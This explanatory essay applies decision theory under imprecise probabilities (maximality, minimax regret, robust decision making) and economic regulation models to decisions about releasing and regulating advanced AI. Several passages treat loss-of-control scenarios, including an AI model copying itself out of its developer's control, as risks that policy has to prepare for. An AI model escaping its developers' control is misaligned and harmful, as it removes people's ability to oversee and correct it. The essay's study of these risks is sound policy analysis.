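| Proceed | 89 | 34 | −120 |
| Patchy | 35.6 | 13.6 | −48 |
| Delay | 19.8 | 18.8 | 16 |

Patchy is not the best option at any probability, so E-admissibility excludes it. Maximality permits it because neither alternative is better than Patchy at every probability. Patchy is better than Delay at 1% and better than Proceed at 20%.

This looks like a flaw in maximality, but E-admissibility is also odd, because it permits Patchy against Proceed alone and against Delay alone, but not when both are available. The two rules agree if the developer can randomise. Proceeding with probability one third, and otherwise delaying, has a higher expected utility than Patchy at every probability in the range, so maximality excludes Patchy as well. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018), a survey by Troffaes,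 gives the general result that the two rules coincide once mixtures of options are allowed.

Both rules permit the same choices among the original three options. The next table compares the rules with maxmin expected utility for different ranges of p.

| Range of p | Maxmin expected utility chooses | Maximality and E-admissibility permit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 20% | Delay | Proceed, Staged, Delay |
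| 1% to 10% | Staged | Proceed, Staged |
| 5% to 20% | Delay | Staged, Delay |
| 5% to 14% | Staged | Staged |

An ambiguity-averse developer regards Delay as the right choice in the first row. A developer who uses maximality regards it as one of three acceptable choices, and would not object to a colleague who proceeds. This makes maximality less useful for settling a dispute, but it also means that a single high estimate can't force the developer to delay. Adding an estimate can make fewer comparisons unanimous, but never more, so it can't rule out an option that was acceptable before.

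### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) objects that permissive rules allow people to pass up a certain gain. He imagines someone who cares only about money and whose probability for some claim H is the whole interval from 10% to 80%. This person is told in advance about two bets that will be offered one right after the other, with no new evidence about H in between.

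| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet B | win $15 | lose $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |

If p is the probability of H, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p, which ranges from $12.50 to −$5 over the interval. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10, which ranges from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet is therefore optional under both maximality and E-admissibility, so the person may refuse A and then refuse B. They would then gain nothing, although accepting both would have guaranteed them $5. Someone with a single probability for H can't refuse both, because they accept A if p is below 60% and B if p is above 40%.

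Elga considers several repairs. One is to bet according to the midpoint of the interval, here 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45, but if evidence can justify an exact price, it is unclear why it couldn't justify an exact probability. Another is to say that refusing A narrows the interval to 60–80%, so the person will accept B. Elga objects that, by the same reasoning, choosing to wear a raincoat would make people more confident of rain.

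A third repair requires anyone who refuses A to plan to accept B, and to keep to that plan. Elga replies that after someone refuses A, B has the same possible payoffs as if A had never been offered, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently. A bare rule against breaking plans seems to him no better than a rule against breaking mirrors.

The best-known reply is that people can look ahead. In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) shows how this works for someone who uses maxmin expected utility. After accepting A, they would accept B, because that guarantees $5, while refusing has a lowest expected value of −$5. After refusing A, they would also refuse B, because accepting has a lowest expected value of −$7.50. The first decision is therefore between $5 and nothing, so they accept A.

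Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maxmin expected utility escapes his argument. He points out that it has another cost: it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. (Evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, an effect called *dilation*.)

Looking ahead doesn't solve the problem for the permissive rules. Mahtani explains that people who follow them can't predict whether they will accept B, since they may do either. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler weakens Elga's requirement so that it applies only to people who are certain that they will choose rationally later and will remember what they did. He proves that maxmin expected utility meets this weaker requirement, but maximality and E-admissibility do not.

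Defenders of the permissive rules can accept the result, as Levi did. He saw no obligation to rely on the same probability in two separate decisions. Bradley and Steele argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. When people can foresee a series of choices, Bewley's theory applies the unanimity test to whole plans. It therefore rules out refusing both bets, which is worse than accepting both under every prior.

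Elga would ask why anyone should stick to such a plan. The question is hard to answer for an individual who can freely change their mind. It matters less for a company or a government, which can often choose between whole plans at the start by signing a contract or passing a rule that covers both decisions.

### Cluelessness about the long run

Imprecise probabilities have their most radical consequences for people who want to do as much good as possible, counting everyone equally, however far in the future they live. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea what most of our actions will lead to in the long run. For example, a priest in Passau reported that his predecessor had saved Adolf Hitler, then a boy, from drowning in the Danube.

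Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that some of this ignorance is harmless. If an action is as likely to have some remote bad effect as the matching good one, the two cancel out. She was more worried by what she called *complex cluelessness*, where there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, insecticide-treated bed nets save children from malaria, but they may also change the size of the population. It may grow because more children survive, or shrink because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer. It is also unclear whether a larger or smaller population would be better.

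Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, combines this problem with maximality. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children in the United States. An average wish costs about $7,500. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation needed between $757 and $3,197 to do as much good as saving a young child's life. The direct effects of donating are therefore far better for the nets than for the wishes.

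But the direct effects may be a tiny part of the total. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that cutting the risk of human extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. By that estimate, raising the risk by one in ten quadrillion would be enough to cancel out the benefit of saving one child's life. Nobody can rule out that distributing nets changes the risk by that much, in either direction. If even one admissible probability function favours Make-A-Wish overall, maximality permits a donor to choose that charity.

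E-admissibility might not permit giving to Make-A-Wish, because it requires an option to be best under at least one probability function. Suppose Make-A-Wish beats bed nets under a function on which nets are expected to cause harmful population growth. A family-planning charity would presumably do better still under that function, so Make-A-Wish may never be best. Mogensen thinks this depends on whether suitable alternatives exist, since a family-planning charity could also have unwelcome side effects.

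He expects the problem to extend to work on the risks of AI, because nobody can observe whether an attempt to shape the far future has succeeded. For example, research that makes AI systems easier to control might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also make the systems more profitable and shorten the time available to prepare. If the admissible estimates of its net effect run from a 0.5-point fall in the risk to a 0.2-point rise, maximality permits a donor either to fund the research or to decline.

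Mogensen's donor can at least describe the effects that are hard to weigh, but DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, stresses that many of the futures that matter have not occurred to anyone. He replaces expected value with an "unawareness-inclusive" version, which has to be imprecise because we have so little basis for judging what the missing possibilities are like or how likely they are. He concludes that people have no impartial altruistic reason to prefer one strategy to another. Because he doesn't claim that the unknown effects are bad on balance, his argument supports pausing AI no more than racing ahead.

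Many readers take this conclusion as proof that a premise is wrong, since a theory seems useless as a guide if it doesn't favor saving a child over granting a wish. Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations are correct, but says he can't find a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty. The lack of guidance is a drawback of the view, but it doesn't show that better guidance exists. The conclusion also doesn't affect reasons to save a child that don't depend on the total consequences, such as a duty to help people in need.

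Some critics would go back to using best estimates. Greaves considered this response and allowed that it might be right. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats the problem as one of fragile estimates, which would change a great deal with further thought. A donor can still act on a fragile estimate while looking for better evidence.

In 2026, Grilo posted a summary of Elga's article under its original title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, and cited the article as a reason not to worry about unawareness. But Elga requires only that each person's probabilities be precise, and he allows that the same evidence might permit different people to hold different ones. Two donors could then reach opposite conclusions about AI research, each with a precise probability and neither making a mistake. Each would have guidance, but it would depend on a probability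 that the evidence didn't settle.

Others accept imprecision and reject maximality. *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* argues that probability functions range gradually from plausible to implausible. Under maximality, including one borderline function in the set can eliminate a clear preference, and the choice to include it may be arbitrary. This objection is strong when nearly all the plausible functions agree, but it helps less with AI research if well-informed people are divided over whether the work does more good than harm.

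Another proposal is to leave out the effects that nobody can assess. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous essay, describes two versions by Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé. In the bottom-up version, a donor sets aside everyone for whom it is indeterminate which option is better, and adds up the effects on everyone else. The donor would then count the children who would sleep under the nets, but leave out most people in the distant future. This restores the case for the nets, but it would weaken the case for AI research meant mainly to benefit those distant people. The result may also depend on how the donor divides up the effects, for instance by person or by period.

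### The status quo when AI is advancing

If the admissible priors rank the options for advanced AI differently, inertia means keeping the status quo. Because capabilities change every few months, the status quo could be either continuing to develop AI or holding capabilities at their current level.

Bewley defines the status quo as planned behaviour, so rejecting a new alternative means carrying on with existing plans. This favours continuing, at least for the companies. A company that already plans to release its system everywhere would switch to Delay only if every admissible probability of danger were above 7.4%. A regulator whose rules keep new systems off the market unless it approves them would switch from Delay to Proceed only if every admissible probability were below 7.4%. With a range of 1% to 20%, the company proceeds and the regulator delays, although they have the same evidence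 and values. The public never adopted the company's plan, so it is unclear why that plan should be the default for a decision that affects everyone.

Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, offers a different justification for favouring the status quo. She assumes that people dislike not knowing what an action will lead to, and that the status quo is free of this uncertainty. The second assumption is reasonable for someone deciding whether to keep a familiar job, but false of continued AI development, whose consequences are disputed. Holding capabilities at today's level would keep the technology familiar, but a lasting worldwide halt would need monitoring and enforcement that nobody has tried, so its consequences are uncertain too. Her argument therefore favours neither option.

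Inertia therefore can't settle whether to continue or stop. Rationality doesn't require inertia, so neither side can call the other irrational for rejecting its default. The unanimity test can still support smaller steps. For a developer committed to a staged release, the research programme described earlier, which halves the chance of danger, would pass under every prior even if it lowered the payoff by one point. To choose between continuing and stopping, the developer needs another way to decide among the permitted options, such as comparing how much they might regret each one.

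## Regret, robustness and resilience

The *regret* of a choice is the gap between its outcome and the outcome the best available option would have produced in the same circumstances. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) credits the idea of regret to a 1951 article by Savage, published three years before his axioms for expected utility.

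### Minimax regret

At a 1% chance of danger, a developer who delays gets 19.8 instead of the 89 from proceeding, a regret of 69.2. At a 20% chance, a developer who proceeds gets −120 instead of the 16 from delaying, a regret of 136.

| Option | Regret at p = 1% | Regret at p = 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 136 | 136 |
| Staged | 22.7 | 20 | 22.7 |
| Delay | 69.2 | 0 | 69.2 |

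No probability between the two extremes gives any option a larger regret, so the developer chooses Staged under minimax regret. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer would choose Delay, because that rule does not count how much Delay gives up if the system is safe. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) repeats a common complaint that maximin is unreasonably pessimistic, and recommends minimax regret when people cannot easily settle on a prior.

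A single high estimate also has less influence. When nine advisers say 2% and a tenth says 20%, the largest regrets are 136 for Proceed, 20 for Staged and about 58 for Delay. The tenth adviser therefore moves the developer from Proceed to Staged, but not as far as Delay.

The result changes if the developer has no range and can only compare outcomes. If the system is safe, the regrets are 0 for Proceed, 30 for Staged and 80 for Delay. If it is dangerous, they are 1000, 300 and 0. The largest regrets are 1000, 300 and 80, so the developer chooses Delay.

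The developer's choice therefore still depends heavily on the range. If the lower end is fixed at 1%, a developer using minimax regret chooses Proceed when the upper end is below about 7%, Staged when it is between 7% and 34%, and Delay when it is higher. Under maxmin expected utility, the developer switches from Proceed to Staged at 4.1% and from Staged to Delay at 14.3%.

The economist Charles Manski has spent decades working out where such ranges should come from. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) criticises "incredible certitude", his name for exact predictions that depend on assumptions nobody can support. He starts from what can be inferred from the data alone. Suppose 60% of patients took a drug and 80% of those survived. If everyone had taken it, between 48% and 88% would have survived, depending on how the other patients would have responded.

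Extra assumptions narrow the range but make it less credible. In one of Manski's examples, the data show a survival rate of 40–70% for one doctor's patients, 20–60% for a second's and 50–100% for a third's. If we assume that all three groups would respond equally well, the rate must be between 50% and 60%, where the three ranges overlap.

Manski's basic range for the chance of danger is as wide as the share of cases nobody has observed. Before a new AI system is released, that share is 100%, so the chance of danger could be anything from 0 to 100%, and minimax regret favours Delay. To justify a staged release, the developer has to assume that the new system resembles earlier ones, and that assumption is as disputed here as it was when counting past releases.

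Manski's *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) shows that when neither of two options is clearly better, mixing them always lowers the largest regret. If the developer could choose only between Staged and Delay, the largest regret would be 20 for Staged and 46.5 for Delay. Choosing Staged with a probability of 70% lowers the largest expected regret to 14.

A health service can achieve this by giving a new drug to 70% of patients. A developer could release a system in 70% of its markets, but if the danger is that the system escapes human control, releasing it in one market may be enough to cause a disaster. Deciding by lottery would avoid that problem, but after the draw the possible regret is again 20 or 46.5.

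Minimax regret can also be combined with ordinary probabilities. The climate study described earlier, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, averages over the uncertain numbers within each model and uses minimax regret only to choose between policies when the models disagree. An AI developer could do the same with two rival theories of how dangerous systems arise.

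### How an unchosen option can change the result

The main objection to minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose p lies between 1% and 30%, and only Staged and Delay are available. The largest regret is 55 for Staged and 46.5 for Delay, so the developer chooses Delay. If Proceed becomes available, the developer will not choose it, because its largest regret is 244. But Proceed is the best choice at 1%, so adding it raises the largest regret of Delay to 69.2, and the developer now chooses Staged.

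This seems irrational to many theorists, since adding Proceed gives the developer no new information about the other two options. A defender could say that people who have to justify a decision afterwards will be asked about every option they turned down. That explains the behaviour, but the behaviour also gives whoever draws up the list of options some control over the decision. A company that wants permission for a staged release could strengthen its case by adding a reckless release to the list.

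### Robust Decision Making

Since about 2000, Robert Lempert and others at RAND, where Ellsberg once worked, have developed a practical method for similar problems called *Robust Decision Making*, or RDM. Instead of predicting the future and then choosing a plan, analysts start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

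1. The people involved in the decision agree on goals, list what they are unsure about and propose plans.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times under different assumptions and record how each plan performs.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions that make a plan fail.
4. They compare ways of fixing those weaknesses, then test the revised plans in the same way until the group settles on one.

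A water agency in Southern California used the method in 2007 to check a 25-year plan that had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases and counted it as failing if costs were at least 20% above the original estimate. It failed in about 120 of them. Costs were high only when rainfall fell by at least 10%, a smaller share of that rain reached the aquifers, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

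Failures fell to about 30 when the agency kept the same plan but reviewed it every five years and acted if the gap between supply and demand grew too large. Also expanding recycling and water storage cut failures to 25. Most of the improvement therefore came from agreeing in advance to change course.

RDM can also settle an argument without agreement on the probabilities. In 2007 Congress debated whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that two mattered most for the cost to taxpayers: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would later pay. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Almost any other assumption led to the opposite conclusion, and Congress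 renewed the guarantee.

The AI developer could test Staged in this way. Suppose the harm from a dangerous staged release is also uncertain and might be much worse than −300. At a 5% chance of danger, Staged is worth less than 0 only if the harm exceeds 1,330. That threshold falls to 630 at 10% and 280 at 20%. The plan fails when the chance of danger and the harm are both high, so the developer should look for ways to limit the harm. A shutdown procedure that reliably kept the harm below 280 would keep the value of Staged above 0 across the whole range.

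Lempert (2025) makes a broader case for such methods in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*. He argues that when the world is changing quickly, experts who offer predictions often lose the public's trust and make good decisions harder. He recommends that they use several models, keep learning, and plan with the people affected.

The water and insurance cases support him, but in both, analysts had a usable model of how causes lead to costs. Nobody has a comparable model of how a decision about training an AI leads to a loss of control. Ten thousand runs of a poor model would cover only the possibilities its builders had thought of, so RDM does not solve the problem of unawareness.

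### Good enough under most assumptions

The decision rule usually associated with RDM is *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the option that meets an acceptable standard under the widest range of assumptions. The choice of standard has a large effect on the developer's decision:

| Lowest acceptable value | Proceed passes | Staged passes | Delay passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to 9.1% | up to 18.9% | at every p |
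| 25 | up to 6.8% | up to 12.2% | never |
| 60 | up to 3.6% | up to 2.7% | never |

The developer chooses Delay in the first row, Staged in the second and Proceed in the third, switching at standards of about 17 and 55. Someone who insists on a very good result will take the boldest option, because no other option can deliver it.

The rule also ignores how badly an option fails. With a standard of 25, Proceed and Staged both fail at a 20% chance of danger, although Proceed is worth −120 and Staged is worth −4. This is a serious weakness when failure could be catastrophic.

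In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) trace the appeal of robust satisficing to the fact that the best plan under one estimate may be disastrous under others that the evidence also allows. Robust satisficing guards against this and, unlike maxmin expected utility, still takes the moderate priors into account. They add that the rule has to be defended by argument, because plans for the distant future have no track record yet.

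Their main worry is that the rule may reintroduce probabilities. Saying that one option passes under more priors than another requires measuring how large each group of priors is, and that measure looks like a second-order probability. In the developer's problem the choice of measure makes no difference, because every option does worse as p rises, so an option that passes up to a higher p passes under more priors on any measure. The choice can matter elsewhere. Suppose one plan is acceptable from 1% to 10% and another from 8% to 20%. The second covers more of the range in percentage points, by 12 to 9. But if the chances are written as "one in *N*", the first covers 90 of the 95 units of *N* and the second only 7.5.

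Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that such weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the priors is correct. Someone who thinks the evidence supports nothing more precise than the whole range of priors would deny that exactly one of them is correct. But the reply fails for the many RDM studies that count possible futures rather than priors, because exactly one future will happen.

They also compare the priors to voters. If each voter picks only one option, similar options split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters favour combining a carbon tax with subsidies and 40% favour a tax alone. If there are two versions of the combined policy, each may get 30%, and the tax alone wins. Under robust satisficing, a prior can count in favour of several options, so similar options need not split the vote.

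This protection requires a fixed standard for "good enough". RDM studies usually define "good enough" as having a small regret, so adding an option can change the winner, as it did for the developer. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. Runaway warming that made the planet uninhabitable would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, but in that case no option would have a large regret. They do not endorse the rule, because another voting method might work even better.

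### Attempts to apply this to AI

Work on AI has so far borrowed the ideas of robust decision making more than its simulations. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and say little about what to do if prevention fails. For example, a model might copy itself out of a company's control but fail to improve itself further, and nobody would know how serious the situation was. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would state in advance what they would do in such scenarios. They might also post bonds, which they would lose if they did not act.

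Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, ask what governments would need to be able to do. They collected scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks, choosing them to differ as much as possible rather than for their likelihood. They then listed 65 government capabilities and, as a pilot, rated 13 of them against the scenarios.

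Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing a deployed model. The ranking is based on the judgements of a small team, which rated each capability at most twice and considers the ranking tentative.

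The agreement between rules is still encouraging because it suggests that governments could start preparing before they settle how cautious to be. But the worry about hidden probabilities applies here too, since counting every scenario equally gives most weight to the most common kind of scenario on the list. When American officials drew up 15 national planning scenarios in the 2000s, 12 concerned terrorism, and this skewed the capabilities they planned for. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their own list acts as a set of weights.

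A fuller version of RDM for AI exists only as a 2026 proposal. The proposed software would generate tens of thousands of futures, with shocks such as a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, so that think tanks could find out where their policies fail. One risk is that think tanks using the same model would all overlook the same things.

### Resilience and "normal" technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists whose newsletter Tokson was answering, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to spread over decades. They accept that they may be wrong, but do not think anyone can settle the matter by estimating probabilities. So they too want policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

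Robust policies are difficult to find because measures against one danger can increase another. Allowing only a few companies to build powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligent system. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to flaws in the same few models. "AI as Normal Technology" therefore argues that compromise between the two views is unlikely to work.

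They would start by reducing the uncertainty. Governments could fund research into how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report failures, and tell researchers what kinds of evidence would be useful. A Bayesian would also support these measures, as long as the findings might change a decision.

Their broader strategy is *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs in order to limit the damage when it does. They divide the policies into four groups:

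- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the knowledge and expertise that good policy needs, for example through research funding and transparency rules;
- direct defences that help whatever happens, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers;
- spreading AI and its oversight more widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one.

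Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They acknowledge that the fourth might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but recommend pursuing it cautiously while being ready to change course. Changing course is easier for some measures than for others. A government can merge two regulators, for example, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

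The "no regret" label also applies only to the policies. Declining to restrict AI in the meantime is a separate choice that can lead to large regret. If the chance of danger is 20%, a developer who is free to proceed and does so has a regret of 136.

### If the high estimates are right

Suppose that resilience halves the harm from a dangerous system, whether the developer releases it everywhere or in stages. At a 20% chance of danger, Proceed rises from −120 to −20 and Staged from −4 to 26, while Delay stays at 16. Resilience makes a staged release better than waiting, which is a large benefit. But Proceed becomes the best option only if resilience removes about 83% of the harm. If the high estimates are right, "no regret" policies reduce the benefits lost through caution but probably do not replace it.

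How much harm resilience measures could remove depends on the kind of disaster. Hospitals can keep backups and repair their systems after a cyberattack, but after a permanent loss of control over AI, there might be nobody able to make repairs.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Existing institutions could handle parts of a biological or cyber crisis without special preparation, but were much less ready for a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. Improving one capability at a time may therefore achieve little until nearly all are in place. Mengesha wants much more investment in resilience but still thinks that expected-value calculations about existential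 risk favor prevention.

Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), Thompson had questioned whether AI is normal. He accepted much of their view of the economy but argued that AI's unforeseen dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

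They answer that such restrictions need an unusually strong justification, particularly those that come before any demonstrated harm, fall on companies rather than on the criminals who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They also think restrictions gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. Governments should use those months to strengthen the defences of hospitals, schools and power grids, and to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

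The essay partly accepts the case for staged release. It grants that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that limiting access might help in the short run. But it is about people misusing AI and does not discuss systems that escape their developers' control, where resilience looks weakest.

It also admits that governments have neglected resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund it. Even transparency rules and legal protection for safety researchers, no-regret policies that both camps support, had produced no concrete federal action. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that, without investment in resilience, governments may be forced into harsher, less effective restrictions.

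Some people reach similar policies from the opposite starting point. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with earlier tools but suggests that the pair's policy conclusions may be correct, since slowing down defences while attackers speed up is especially dangerous. Robust policies are supposed to make this kind of agreement possible.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) also advise against heavy regulation for now, but they want governments to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and flexible legal powers. They argue that the stakes are high enough for even a 5% chance of helping to justify the cost. This expected-value argument works only if the spending does no harm. They concede that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and serious dangers are appearing.

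None of these proposals includes an exact point for moving from preparing to restricting. The water agency could set a trigger in advance because it could measure the gap between supply and demand every five years. The AI developer's corresponding trigger is p = 14.3%, the point at which Delay overtakes Staged, but the developer would need an estimate of p to use it.

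## Models of AI regulation without agreed probabilities

A trigger for restrictions works only if people can find out how dangerous AI is before it is too late to act. Since 2023, several economists have modelled how a regulator should tax, cap or slow a new technology while its dangers become clearer. The simplest models start from a known probability of disaster and provide a benchmark for later ones, in which the regulator knows less.

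### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) describes an economy in which every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes at a random date, and every industry using the technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. Some of those industries can't switch back.

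Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is. Each year without a disaster is good news, so μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman set μ, the initial probability of a disaster, at 20%. They chose twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts because they also count lesser harms. If λ, the rate at which a disaster would arrive, is 5% a year, μ falls to 8.4% after 20 years without a disaster and to 3.3% after 40.

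An industry should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck with it. That loss is the product of μ, λ, the chance that the industry can't switch back, and the cost of being stuck. The industries with the least potential damage should therefore switch first. In the main example, damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, half the industries can't switch back, and the old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

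In the model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because faster improvement makes a disaster worse and makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Under the formula, after 40 years without a disaster, about 78% of industries have adopted the technology when improvement is slower and 30% when it is faster. If damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

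Without regulation, firms switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a tax set separately for each industry would correct this. A ban on the most dangerous uses until a fixed date would be cruder but could still help.

### Learning by using

In this model, evidence arrives at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, instead assumes that harms appear only when the technology is used, and that people are more likely to notice them as use increases.

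His model has two periods. Let b be the benefit of full use in one period, d the damage if the technology is harmful, p the probability that it is, and δ the weight on the second period. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile if p is below b/d. If society can withdraw the technology after seeing harm, the limit rises to

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

For the developer choosing between Proceed and an option worth 0, b is 100 and d is 1100. With δ at 0.9, the limit rises from 9.1% to 16.0%. At 15%, releasing the system loses 65 points on average in the first period, but the developer then knows whether to continue, and that knowledge is worth 76.5 points.

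The result is less favourable to release if nobody can withdraw the system. The developer should then release it everywhere only if p is at most 5%, and partially if p is between 5% and almost 11%. A developer who can't learn anything would be less cautious when p is between 5% and 9.1%, but more cautious just above 9.1%.

A two-year version of the running example shows why the two models lead to different advice. Suppose p is 10%, the payoffs are yearly, nobody can undo a release, and a year of tests would expose 80% of dangerous systems. A clean result lowers p to 2.2%, low enough to make Proceed the best choice in the second year.

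| First-year choice | Two-year value if tests work in a laboratory | Two-year value if tests need a released system |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 88 | 51 |
| Staged | 79 | 79 |
| Proceed | −20 | −20 |

Even if the probabilities and payoffs are the same, the developer should wait in one case and begin a staged release in the other. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well for drugs and building materials, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to a product. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a trial but do damage once millions of people use it.

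The value of learning about AI by using it probably depends on the danger. Effects on schools or jobs mostly appear once AI is in use, and society can respond to them. Learning by using is worth much less if the first clear sign of danger is a permanent loss of control, because there might be no later chance to apply the lesson.

In both models, everyone assigns the same probability to harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) let developers disagree about the risks and assume that the regulator can't observe what each developer expects. Taxes then fail to produce the best outcome. The paper recommends that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a limited trial, then approve or withdraw the system based on the trial's results.

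### A fixed fee and a hard quota

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, study a regulator who knows even less. A developer learns privately about a technology while building it, and the regulator does not know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether there is anything to learn.

The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and both sides start with the same probability for each. The developer chooses how far to develop it and can't reverse any step. At any given belief, the developer wants to go at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because other people bear some of the harm. The regulator announces a payment φ(l) for stopping at level l, and chooses φ to maximise

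min over all learning processes of E[V + φ],

where V is the public's payoff. This is a worst-case rule like maxmin expected utility, but the worst case is over what the developer might learn.

Suppose the level of development can range from 0 to 10 and the technology has a 20% chance of being harmful. The payoffs below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | If beneficial | If harmful |
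|---|---|---|
| Developer | 100l | −100l² |
| Public | 100l | −150l² − 100l³ |

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator can do no better than a fixed fee combined with a hard quota. The quota is the level that maximises the developer's and the public's combined expected payoff at the starting probability, and the fee equals the developer's whole expected gain at that level. Here the quota is level 1 and the fee is 60. The public's expected payoff is 30, so the regulator is guaranteed 90.

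The developer will always pay the fee, because private information can only raise its expected gain, since the developer can ignore whatever it learns. Below the quota, further development costs nothing extra, so the developer stops early only if it has become so pessimistic that the regulator would want to stop too. A tax on each step could make the developer stop when the public would still benefit from more development.

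The quota exists because the regulator can't tell strong optimism from *weak optimism*, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. The most damaging kind of learning produces weak optimism. Bad news about a harmful technology arrives just often enough that its absence keeps the developer willing to continue. In the example, an unregulated developer could reach level 10 believing that the chance of harm was 4.8%, a belief at which the public would have preferred to stop at about level 2.1.

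A tax of 40 per level does not solve the problem. The developer now needs to be more optimistic to continue, but the absence of bad news is more reassuring if such news would have come sooner. The next table gives the regulator's expected payoff, including any fee or tax, with the weak optimism adjusted to each policy.

| Policy | Nobody learns anything | Developer learns the truth at once | Weak optimism |
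|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | −120 | 800 | −6,200 |
| Tax of 40 per level | 70 | 1,120 | about −2,960 |
| Fee of 60, quota at 1 | 90 | 140 | 90 |

If development could go beyond level 10, the losses under weak optimism would grow without limit for any constant tax low enough to let the developer start. A tax that rises steeply enough would prevent this, and a hard quota is the extreme case of such a tax.

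A regulator who insists on the guarantee gives up a lot when the developer learns quickly and accurately, since the tax would then bring in 1,120 instead of 140. A regulator with good reason to expect this might sensibly accept less protection.

The fee is also less convincing for AI than the quota. The public alone would prefer to stop at about 0.76, and the quota is higher because the regulator counts the fee as compensation. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow the regulator to give revenue less weight, and as that weight approaches zero, the quota in the example falls towards 0.76. A quota near 0.76 seems the better guide when the harm might be human extinction.

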